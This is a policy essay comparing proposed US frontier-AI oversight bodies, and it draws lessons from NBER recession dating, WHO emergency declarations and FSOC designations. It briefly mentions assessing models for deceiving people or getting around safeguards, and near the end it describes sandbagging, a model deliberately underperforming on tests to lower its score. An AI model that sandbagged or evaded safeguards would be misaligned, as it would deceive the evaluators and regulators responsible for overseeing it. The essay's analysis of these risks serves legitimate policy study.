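Hassabis based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. The brokers fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it. The AI body would also have federal oversight. Most of its money would come from the industry, because it would need a lot of computing power and staff who could otherwise work for the laboratories. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI, but Hassabis doesn't specify how many seats they would hold or who would appoint them.

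Benchmarks would determine whether a model was "Frontier-class", and a company with such a model would become a "Frontier Lab". Frontier-class models would then undergo a safety assessment for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs that they deceive people or try to get around their safeguards. Most startups and universities would avoid the assessment because their models would score below the benchmark thresholds.

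At first, laboratories would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would update the tests perhaps every quarter and drop any that had saturated. It would consult the laboratories on the early tests, then write its own and keep them secret so that developers couldn't train models to pass them. Once the assessment had proved "effective and robust", every Frontier-class model would have to pass it before deployment in the US, wherever it was developed. If the risks became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the laboratories.

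Hassabis gives no date for the compulsory stage and doesn't say who would decide that the assessment is ready. Bengio saw this as a weakness. According to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), he understood the practical case for starting with companies that volunteer but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system, with independent audits of whether companies met the standards.

Hassabis defines AGI as "a system that exhibits all the cognitive capabilities the brain has" and thinks it is probably a few years away. He doesn't explain why he chose a trigger other than AGI, but he thinks biological and nuclear threats may soon join today's cybersecurity problems, and an AGI trigger could come too late to address them. A model wrongly labelled Frontier-class would only face a review, at least until passing it became compulsory.

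Hassabis expects the Frontier Lab label to carry prestige, so a company would at first want high scores on the qualifying benchmarks. Once the label brought a month's delay and a possible ban, a company near the threshold would have a reason to score low on purpose. By then, the body would need to run the benchmarks itself instead of accepting the developer's figures.

Thirty days would leave little time to fix a dangerous model and test it again, since METR needs one to two weeks or more for a typical evaluation. Yet companies might find even a 30-day delay hard to accept. The Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026) reports that David Robinson, who recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, said the time between model generations "is measured in weeks".

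### Amodei's federal agency

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants a government agency to do the job. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares his plan to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, and reports that from its first day the agency could block a model's release. Altman has proposed a third design, a US-led international forum that would certify countries and companies, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

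Amodei's agency would protect the public sooner if a dangerous model arrived in its first year, because a company could decline Hassabis's voluntary review. But the agency would block products using tests that nobody had yet shown to be reliable. Benchmark designers have had to correct or withdraw several prominent tests, so the agency could well ban a product wrongly. Under Hassabis's plan, the body could find such faults before its verdicts had legal force.

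A public agency would probably depend on the industry's expertise too. The FAA lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers certify their own company's work, a practice that drew heavy criticism after two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed in 2018 and 2019.

Politics could also disrupt the agency. The Commerce Department already has a small AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Kahn reports that its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. The administration had earlier replaced its original choice for the post because he had once worked for Anthropic. Excluding anyone who has worked at a leading laboratory makes conflicts of interest less likely but also rules out many of the people who know how to test these models.

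### Funding, capture and access

Several of Hassabis's rivals praised the proposal. Nadella endorsed it, Altman called it "thoughtful", and Musk called it a good starting point. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who generally opposes technology regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation. The rivals' support suggests that their companies would cooperate, but it doesn't show that the body would be strict. Carmi Levy, an independent technology analyst, called the plan a "self-serving roadmap", according to Kahn.

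FINRA's record gives critics some evidence. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokers who fund it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that its fines are too low and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. When FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it surprisingly labelled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms on securities cases, found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label, though SLCG isn't neutral because its clients sometimes sue brokers.

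*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written by three policy specialists and published by the Council on Foreign Relations, compares industry funding to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies that issued bonds paid for their own ratings. FINRA's main protection is that public members outnumber industry members on its board. The specialists warn that this may not be enough, because public members can develop conflicts of interest over time.

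Besides requiring independent board members, the proposal would bar AI companies from funding the work of defining "safe" or "tested", though they could pay for shared testing equipment. This would protect the definition better than independent members alone, since even they might hesitate to upset companies that paid for the whole organisation. But someone else would have to fund the definition work every year. A simpler compromise would be a fixed levy that companies couldn't withhold after an unwelcome finding.

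Companies could also capture the body by making its procedures too expensive for smaller competitors. Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to complete a complex certification, while startups and open-source developers would struggle. Hassabis's exemption for weaker models partly addresses this objection, but it wouldn't help a startup whose first excellent model had just crossed the threshold, which is the kind of competitor the large laboratories would have most reason to fear.

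The body would also need access to the models. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that outside evaluators currently get access at the company's discretion, under confidentiality agreements and for one release at a time. In September Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. The programme the company announced in November, with staff from four outside organisations, is narrower. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports an objection from Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees and none can read internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

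That dispute supports a legal right of access. A company that controls whom outside evaluators meet can make them more likely to miss a problem that an employee could have told them about, even if it hides no test results. But a body with access to every laboratory's unreleased models would become a prime target for foreign spies. Some of its findings would also be security secrets, so it couldn't always publish its reasons, which would make its verdicts harder to check.

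### What US law lets a private body decide

The Constitution gives Congress the power to make federal law, and courts have resisted attempts to hand that power to private groups. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers and miners set wages and hours for the rest of their industry. Four years later it upheld a revised law under which producers' boards could propose minimum coal prices, because a government commission could approve, reject or change them. A private body may therefore help to write rules, as long as a public body has the final say.

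FINRA stays within that limit because the SEC oversees it. Most firms that trade securities for the public have to join FINRA, so its rules affect them much as a law would. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's new rules before they take effect, can change existing ones, and hears appeals against its penalties.

FINRA tried to expel Alpine Securities, a Utah brokerage, through a fast-track hearing, and the expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC had reviewed it. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that this was probably unconstitutional and barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for requesting a review had passed. The ruling was preliminary and left FINRA's other powers in place. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in 2025.

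The AI equivalent of expulsion would be keeping a developer's model off the US market. By the reasoning in Alpine's case, a private standards body probably couldn't do that without a government review first. Congress could reduce the problem by requiring new models to stay off the market until an agency had confirmed the body's verdict. An emergency order against a model already in use would be harder to arrange, and the agency itself might have to issue it.

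Weak government supervision of a private body may not be enough to satisfy the courts. In 2020 Congress let a private authority write safety and anti-doping rules for horse racing, and the Federal Trade Commission could only check that the rules were consistent with the statute. An appeals court struck this down in 2022. A month later, Congress gave the commission power to change the rules. In 2025 the Supreme Court accepted a system in which a private company estimates the cost of telephone and internet subsidies, because the government agency that uses the estimates still makes the decision.

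Kahn writes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit power to delegate to self-regulatory bodies and oversee them, which is not quite right. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission supervises a similar body for futures traders, and federal energy regulators approve standards that a private organisation writes for the electricity grid. The SEC would be an odd supervisor for tests of what AI systems can do in hacking and biology. Its powers concern securities, so it would almost certainly need a new statute before it could make AI tests binding.

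Frequent revision makes the legal problem worse. Suppose Congress required a licence for any model that met the body's Frontier-class benchmarks. If the statute adopted the benchmarks in force when it passed, Congress would have chosen the standard itself, but the tests could be out of date within a year. If it adopted them "as revised from time to time", the board could change who needed a licence without any official's agreement, and a court might well treat that as private lawmaking. A federal regulation that incorporates a private standard already covers only the edition it names, and the agency has to act again to adopt a newer one.

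Accounting law offers a workable model. A 2002 statute lets the SEC recognise accounting standards written by a private board that meets conditions on independence and funding. The board revises its standards regularly and public companies have to follow them, but the SEC can overrule the board. An AI statute could similarly let an agency recognise the body's tests and reject or replace any of them.

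Approving every revision in advance would be safer in court but much slower. The SEC normally has 45 days to decide on a proposed FINRA rule, but difficult cases can take 240 days. A body that updated its tests every quarter could produce two more versions in that time. Congress might instead let routine test replacements take effect immediately and require approval only for changes to the threshold, since those determine which companies are regulated.

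### Who defines the covered models

The White House, Congress and the AI laboratories have been working on other plans that would also single out the most advanced models. Each plan gives a different party the power to define which models those are.

| Scheme | Who defines the covered models | Basis | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | The body | Benchmarks, with regular updates | Proposal |
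| Executive Order 14409 | The director of the National Security Agency | A classified threshold for hacking ability | In force, but voluntary for developers |
| FRONTIER Act | Congress, with later changes by federal rule | More than 10^26 operations | Bill; no vote by the full House reported |
| The administration's FINRA-style plan | Not reported | Not reported | Stalled |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | The Authority | Benchmarks it would set | Planned; launch not confirmed |

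Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026, asks participating developers to give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to selected partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standards and makes the final decision on whether a model meets them. The public doesn't know what the threshold is.

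Keeping the tests secret is useful because a published list could show an enemy which attacks worry the government most. But outsiders then can't tell whether the NSA has applied its threshold consistently. The Federation of American Scientists suggests having federally funded research centres, such as one at MIT, assess models before the agencies decide. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. Their staff could catch errors without making the tests public. This modest change is probably more realistic than asking the NSA to publish the tests.

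The FRONTIER Act would put the definition in public law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July with four colleagues (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). According to Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026), the bill uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, the same as California's and South Korea's, which officials could adjust by rule. An under secretary in the Commerce Department would write the detailed rules and license private organisations to inspect the companies.

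The heaviest duties depend on a developer's size. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), a company is "very large" if it has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending of a kind the bill specifies. Only those companies would have to hire a licensed verifier. A small company with an exceptionally dangerous model would not need outside verification, though it would still have lighter duties.

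Verifiers would compete for business under this bill instead of working for a single board. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the approach, argues that competition lets testing methods improve without a new law, and that the government can revoke the licence of a verifier that does poor work. But a company might hire the most lenient verifier it can find, much as bond issuers could choose among rating agencies, and the government might revoke that verifier's licence only after the company's model had done harm. Even Fathom wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems early.

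OpenAI supports the bill's independent audits but hasn't endorsed the rest, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee in mid-September, and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Trahan's office says the bill would move the rules in California's frontier safety law to the federal level. If so, the adjustable federal threshold would probably matter far more than California's yearly review of its own threshold.

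### The laboratories' own Authority

Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan for a FINRA-style body under the SEC. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop it. The plan later stalled, and two accounts give different but compatible reasons. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order didn't win enough support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese account, attributes the delay to public opposition from Huang and Meta head Mark Zuckerberg. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

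On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with other companies, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of the year or early in 2027.

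The news aggregator Archyde claims that the Authority has been founded, but this is unconfirmed, and no major news outlet had reported it by 4 December.

李 reports that the Authority would set the benchmarks used to decide which models need an assessment. It would also support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. The founders hadn't decided whether it should run tests itself or leave that to CAISI, which some of them think has too few resources. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, though the organisers hadn't yet approached everyone on their list.

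Dropping government oversight makes the Authority easier to create but leaves it without most of FINRA's power. It could bind only companies that agreed to join, and a member that disliked a verdict might be able to leave. The founders don't expect Meta or many open-source developers to be part of the first assessments. Some people in the industry already worry that the Authority will become a barrier to those competitors, who would have little say in the benchmarks. The three founders would also take a legal risk if they used the Authority to coordinate a slowdown, because US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they sell.

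Congress could later give the Authority's benchmarks legal force, but it would have to add the public supervision that the founders left out. Courts would probably not accept three companies' private definition as the test for what their rivals may release.

Meanwhile the administration has relied on a 308-word voluntary accord, which Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed in late September. Robinson told reporters it was "no substitute for hard law", according to the Los Angeles Times. On 3 December officials met the signatories, now including Meta and Nvidia as well as the three laboratories, to set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. None of the reported milestones includes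 a shared threshold, so two auditors could apply different standards to equally capable models.

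## Expert bodies that declare recessions, health emergencies and financial risk

Economists, doctors and financial regulators also have to apply disputed terms. Governments and experts decide when a slowdown becomes a recession, when a bad outbreak becomes an international emergency, and which large companies could damage the whole economy if they failed, although there are no natural dividing lines. Their records give some evidence of how an AGI board might perform.

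| Label | Who or what applies it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Recession (US) | A committee of economists at a private research organisation | Nothing automatic |
| Extended-benefit period (US) | A formula based on unemployment rates | 13 or 20 more weeks of unemployment benefits |
| Public health emergency of international concern | The Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO), who takes expert advice | Recommendations that countries may ignore |
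| Threat to US financial stability | A council made up mostly of federal regulators | Supervision by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank |

### Recessions and the cost of certainty

A committee at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private nonprofit, sets the dates of US recessions. No law gives the committee this job, though its dates look official. The Commerce Department began printing them in 1961 without endorsing them, and the government publishes no alternative dates.

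NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* defines a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. NBER's dating committee looks mainly at six monthly measures, including employment, incomes, consumer spending and industrial production, but gives them no fixed weights. An extreme result on one part of the definition can make up for a weaker one on another. For example, the slump that began in February 2020 lasted only two months, but NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement June 8, 2020* (2020) had already classed it as a recession, however short it proved, because the fall in jobs and production was so large and widespread.

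Many other countries use a simpler rule that defines a recession as two consecutive quarters of falling GDP. In 2008, that rule would have missed a recession. According to NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement December 1, 2008* (2008), the quarterly GDP estimates available at the time showed a slight fall, two rises and another slight fall, while employment had dropped every month since the previous December. The rule would also have wrongly indicated a recession in 2022, when early estimates showed GDP falling for two quarters. The committee did not declare one, and Frankel, a Harvard economist who sat on the committee in 2008, points out that revised figures later confirmed there had been no recession.

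Achieving this accuracy delays the committee's announcements. It did not announce until 1 December 2008 that a recession had begun in December 2007. By then the investment bank Lehman Brothers had collapsed, and Congress had passed a $700 billion rescue for the financial system without waiting for the committee. The committee announced the February 2020 peak after four months, its shortest delay on record, but the recession had already ended by then. It did not announce the end until July 2021.

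The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) committee that dates US recessions waits before announcing a date so that later revisions to the data won't force it to change one. It has not changed a date since NBER created it in 1978. That record is impressive, although only the committee could have corrected its dates.

The independence of NBER's recession-dating committee rests mostly on custom. NBER's president appoints the members, and one economist, Robert Hall, chaired the committee for 46 years. Christina Romer resigned three days before the November 2008 meeting, in the week Barack Obama named her his chief economic adviser. Her husband, David Romer, stayed on the committee and took part in the decision. The EU's rules for its AI panel would have required him to declare her new job. The family tie hardly mattered because the committee was dating a past event. Nobody needs a right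 of appeal against the committee because no payment or legal duty depends on its announcements.

### Benefits that start by formula

Unemployment benefits in most US states last up to 26 weeks. A law of 1970 extends them when unemployment in a state is high, without anyone having to decide whether there is a recession. Bell, Hedin and colleagues (2021), in *Why Extended UI Benefits were Turned Off Prematurely for Workers*, describe three triggers:

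- In every state, benefits last 13 weeks longer once at least 5% of the workers covered by unemployment insurance are claiming regular benefits, averaged over 13 weeks. That rate must also be at least 120% of the average for the same period in the previous two years.
- A state can add a trigger at 6%, with no comparison with earlier years.
- A state can also use the total unemployment rate, which comes from a monthly survey. A rate of 6.5% brings 13 extra weeks and a rate of 8% brings 20, if unemployment is also at least 10% higher than in either of the last two years.

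The formula is faster than the committee. The Department of Labor announced on 3 May 2020 that Minnesota had crossed the 5% threshold, five weeks before NBER's committee announced the recession.

Seven months later the formula ended Minnesota's extended benefits at the wrong time. The 5% trigger counts only people on regular benefits, so as the slump went on it missed those who had used up their regular benefits and moved to the extensions. The official rate fell to 4.80% even though the share of workers claiming any benefit was rising. If the formula had counted everyone on benefits, the rate would have been 7.41%. More than 25,000 Minnesotans collected extended benefits in the final week, though many soon qualified for a temporary programme that Congress renewed at the end of the year.

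By April 2021, Bell and colleagues had found the same fault in 33 states and territories, where more than 300,000 people had been collecting the benefits. The gap varied in size. In early December 2020, the US Department of Labor's *Trigger Notice No. 2020-47* (2020) listed Alabama's rate as 1.69% on the measure that counts regular claims and 6.0% on the survey measure.

The fault came from a change that Congress made in 1980, and it had already ended California's extended benefits too soon after the 2008 financial crisis. The measure stopped tracking the problem it was meant to detect, even though nobody had manipulated the numbers, and because the rule was automatic, officials could not take this into account. The comparison with earlier years causes a similar problem, because a state where unemployment stays high for long enough no longer looks unusual. The EU's relative threshold for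 AI models has the same weakness.

Besides relying on the triggers, Congress has passed temporary programmes nine times, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). These programmes avoid the faults of a formula but depend on Congress acting in time. Bell and colleagues note that the one passed after the 2008 crisis lapsed five times.

### The Director-General's decision on mpox

The International Health Regulations, a binding agreement among nearly all the world's countries, set three criteria for an international health emergency. The event must be extraordinary, pose a risk to other countries through the spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated international response. WHO's Director-General decides whether to declare an emergency, with advice from a committee of outside experts. The Director-General must also consider what the affected countries report, the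 scientific evidence, and the risks to health and international traffic.

In June 2022, when countries had reported 3,040 cases of mpox, then called monkeypox, the committee advised against declaring an emergency. By its next meeting on 21 July, the total was above 14,500, and the members could not agree. Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus told reporters that nine were against a declaration and six in favour, though he stressed that they had not formally voted, according to WHO (2022). He declared the emergency two days later and called himself a "tie-breaker", although the majority had opposed a declaration. No Director-General had declared an emergency without the committee's recommendation since the current Regulations were adopted in 2005.

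WHO's report of the meeting lists the members' reasons. Some opponents thought the disease was mild and noted that cases were levelling off in several countries. But many of their objections concerned the effects of a declaration. They feared it would increase stigma against gay men, especially in countries that criminalise homosexuality, and lead people at little risk to demand scarce vaccines. Supporters expected a declaration to bring money and political attention.

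None of those effects bears on whether the outbreak met the three criteria. The experts had to classify an event, but they also considered the consequences of doing so. Members of an AGI board would probably do the same. A member who thought a licensing law too harsh might demand stronger evidence of AGI, perhaps without noticing. WHO's arrangement at least lets the Director-General weigh the consequences openly. An AGI board could ask its members to judge separately whether a system is AGI and what to do about it.

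An ethics officer checked every member present for conflicts of interest and found none. The Director-General is less independent, because the governments whose outbreaks he judges also elect him. Only those governments can formally challenge him. A country that disputes how WHO has applied the Regulations can take the matter to the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of member states, but not to an ordinary court.

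Critics have accused WHO of declaring emergencies both too readily and too slowly. It declared one over swine flu in 2009, and the disease turned out to be milder than many people had feared. In 2014 it didn't declare one over Ebola in West Africa until August, by which time more than 900 people had died.

Tedros moved much faster in May 2026, when Ebola broke out in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. He declared an emergency before convening a committee. The Whistler's *DRC-Uganda Ebola Emergency Followed IHR Procedures* reports that no Director-General had done this before. TimesLIVE's *WHO declares Ebola outbreak in DRC, Uganda health emergency of international concern* (2026) reports that laboratories had confirmed two cases in Kampala and eight in the Congolese province of Ituri, where another 246 were suspected. The committee met afterwards to advise on what countries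 should do.

Even a fast declaration doesn't control an epidemic. By mid-November there had been more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths (WHO, 2026). Uganda did much better. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) reports that the country had found no new cases between 16 July and the committee's August meeting. The same declaration covered both Uganda and Congo, so something else must explain the difference, such as the fighting in eastern Congo.

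### A second level of alert

In January 2020, the committee on COVID-19 was divided over whether to recommend declaring an emergency, and it suggested that WHO consider an intermediate level of alert. Governments later added a level above the existing one instead. MIA's *WHO updates global health rules to strengthen pandemic preparedness* (2025) reports that the Director-General has been able to declare this higher alert, a "pandemic emergency", since 19 September 2025.

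An outbreak must first qualify as an international emergency. It must also have spread widely among and within several countries, overwhelmed health systems and caused substantial social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of doing so. It must also require faster and broader international action than an ordinary emergency. The words "high risk" allow a declaration before health systems are overwhelmed. In May, Tedros applied the new test to the Ebola outbreak and found that it qualified as an international emergency but did not meet the higher standard.

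An AGI law could tie its duties to the levels of Google DeepMind's grid in the same way. An international definition is also hard to revise, as WHO's experience shows. Governments can reject amendments, and WHO's *Update from the World Health Organization* reports that the latest version was in force for 184 of the 197 countries covered by the International Health Regulations. The United States is among the countries that rejected it. If countries revised an international definition of AGI this way, the same model could qualify as AGI in some countries and not in others.

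### Why a judge freed MetLife

Of these bodies, only the Financial Stability Oversight Council applies a label that places a heavy burden on a particular company. Congress created it in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after the government had rescued the insurer AIG. Unlike FINRA, it is part of the government, and the Treasury Secretary chairs it. Most of its ten voting members run federal financial agencies, and only one is an independent expert, whose field must be insurance.

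The Council can place a financial company that isn't a bank under Federal Reserve supervision if trouble at the company, or the nature of its business, could threaten US financial stability. The Act lists ten considerations, such as the company's debts and its ties to other large firms, and lets the Council add any other risk-related factor. Like the EU's list for AI models, this list doesn't assign weights. At least seven members, including the Treasury Secretary, have to agree.

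In 2012 the Council published guidance on how it would decide. It would first screen for companies that had at least $50 billion in assets and exceeded one of five other thresholds, such as $20 billion of debt. It would then use three kinds of evidence to judge how much damage each remaining company's failure would do, and three more to judge how vulnerable the company was to failing.

In December 2014, after a detailed review of about 17 months, the Council designated MetLife, the country's largest life insurer. Nine members voted in favour. Only Roy Woodall, the insurance specialist, voted against. He thought his colleagues had relied on implausible scenarios. A majority of officials can therefore outvote the only member chosen for knowledge of the industry.

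MetLife sued, and on 30 March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer overturned the designation. The Act let her ask only whether the decision was "arbitrary and capricious", a standard that normally favours the government. She did not decide whether MetLife's failure would endanger the economy. She objected to how the Council had reached its conclusion, for three reasons:

- The guidance had promised to assess how vulnerable a company was to failing. The Council assumed that MetLife was already in trouble and looked only at the damage, while denying that it had changed its approach. An agency may change its policy, but it has to acknowledge and explain the change.
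- The guidance had described a threat as damage severe enough to impair the financial system or the wider economy. The Council explained how losses could spread from MetLife to other firms, but didn't properly estimate how large they would be.
- The Council refused to consider what the designation would cost MetLife. The company had argued that the extra requirements could make it weaker. Collyer relied on a Supreme Court ruling from the year before, which had required an environmental agency to consider costs before it regulated power plants.

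The government appealed but dropped the appeal in January 2018 under a new administration, so no higher court ruled on her reasoning. By the end of that year the Council had also withdrawn its designations of the other three companies, AIG, Prudential and GE Capital.

The Council then rewrote its guidance twice. In 2019 it promised to try first to deal with risky activities across the industry, to estimate how likely a company was to fail, and to designate a company only if the benefits justified the costs. In 2023, under another administration, it dropped all three commitments, although the statute had not changed. An AGI board made up of political appointees could also change its definition after an election, even without new evidence about AI.

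Nobody can say how accurate the Council's four designations were. None of the companies failed under Federal Reserve supervision, but that could mean either that the supervision worked or that the companies were never dangerous. A board that blocked a model's release would have the same difficulty proving it was right.

### Where the comparison with AGI breaks down

A regulator needs a verdict on an AI system by the time it is released, whereas people can act without waiting for a recession committee or a forecasting vote such as LEAP's. OpenAI reported on GPT-6.2 Astra within three months of releasing GPT-6 Astra, so a board that ruled as quickly as NBER's recession committee ever has would have ruled on GPT-6 Astra after its successor had appeared.

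WHO is closer to what an AGI regulator would need, since it can act on a risk before the worst has happened. It also has more room for error. A mistaken declaration can cause real harm, but the recommendations that follow aren't binding, and the Director-General can end an emergency, as he did for mpox in May 2023. False alarms would be much more harmful under an AGI law that imposed a ban. Failing to raise an alarm could be even worse, because a developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them.

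The evidence for recessions also differs from the evidence for AGI. Economists disagree about which measures matter most, but they mostly accept the statistics themselves. Government agencies collect them regularly, and few employers have a reason to lie in a survey to delay the declaration of a recession. NBER's chronology goes back to 1854, so its committee can compare each new slump with dozens of earlier ones. There is no agreed statistic for general intelligence in machines and no past case of AGI, so an AGI board's first important decision would also be the first test of its method.

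AI developers are more like governments facing an outbreak than employers answering a survey. A government may hide an epidemic to protect its trade and tourism, as China did with SARS in 2003. The revised International Health Regulations that followed let WHO use reports from other sources, such as doctors and journalists, and ask the country to respond within 24 hours. An AGI board could have a similar power to act on information from employees and outside testers. But a spreading virus will eventually reach hospitals in other countries, whereas a laboratory can keep a capable model to itself for months.

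Companies can also influence the result by changing what the experts measure. GE Capital sold most of its business after the Council designated it, and in 2016 the Council withdrew the designation. That was a success, because a smaller company with less short-term debt was less dangerous. Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests, would also lower an AI model's score, but the model would remain just as capable.

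MetLife's victory would worry an AGI board more than anything in the other two cases. Collyer held the Council to guidance it had published only two years before the designation. A board that replaced its tests every few months would have many more chances to depart from its own rules, and a company facing a ban would have a strong reason to look for any departure. The board could reduce this risk by publishing its reasons for each change and stating which version of the tests applied to each model.

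Full hearings and written reasons would still take time. In an emergency, the Dodd-Frank Act lets the Council skip the advance notice and hearing if two-thirds of its members agree, and hear the company afterwards. The same approach could keep a dangerous AI system off the market for a few weeks while the board prepared a decision that courts would uphold. The board would still need enough evidence to justify declaring an emergency, and the developer would hold most of the evidence about an unreleased model.
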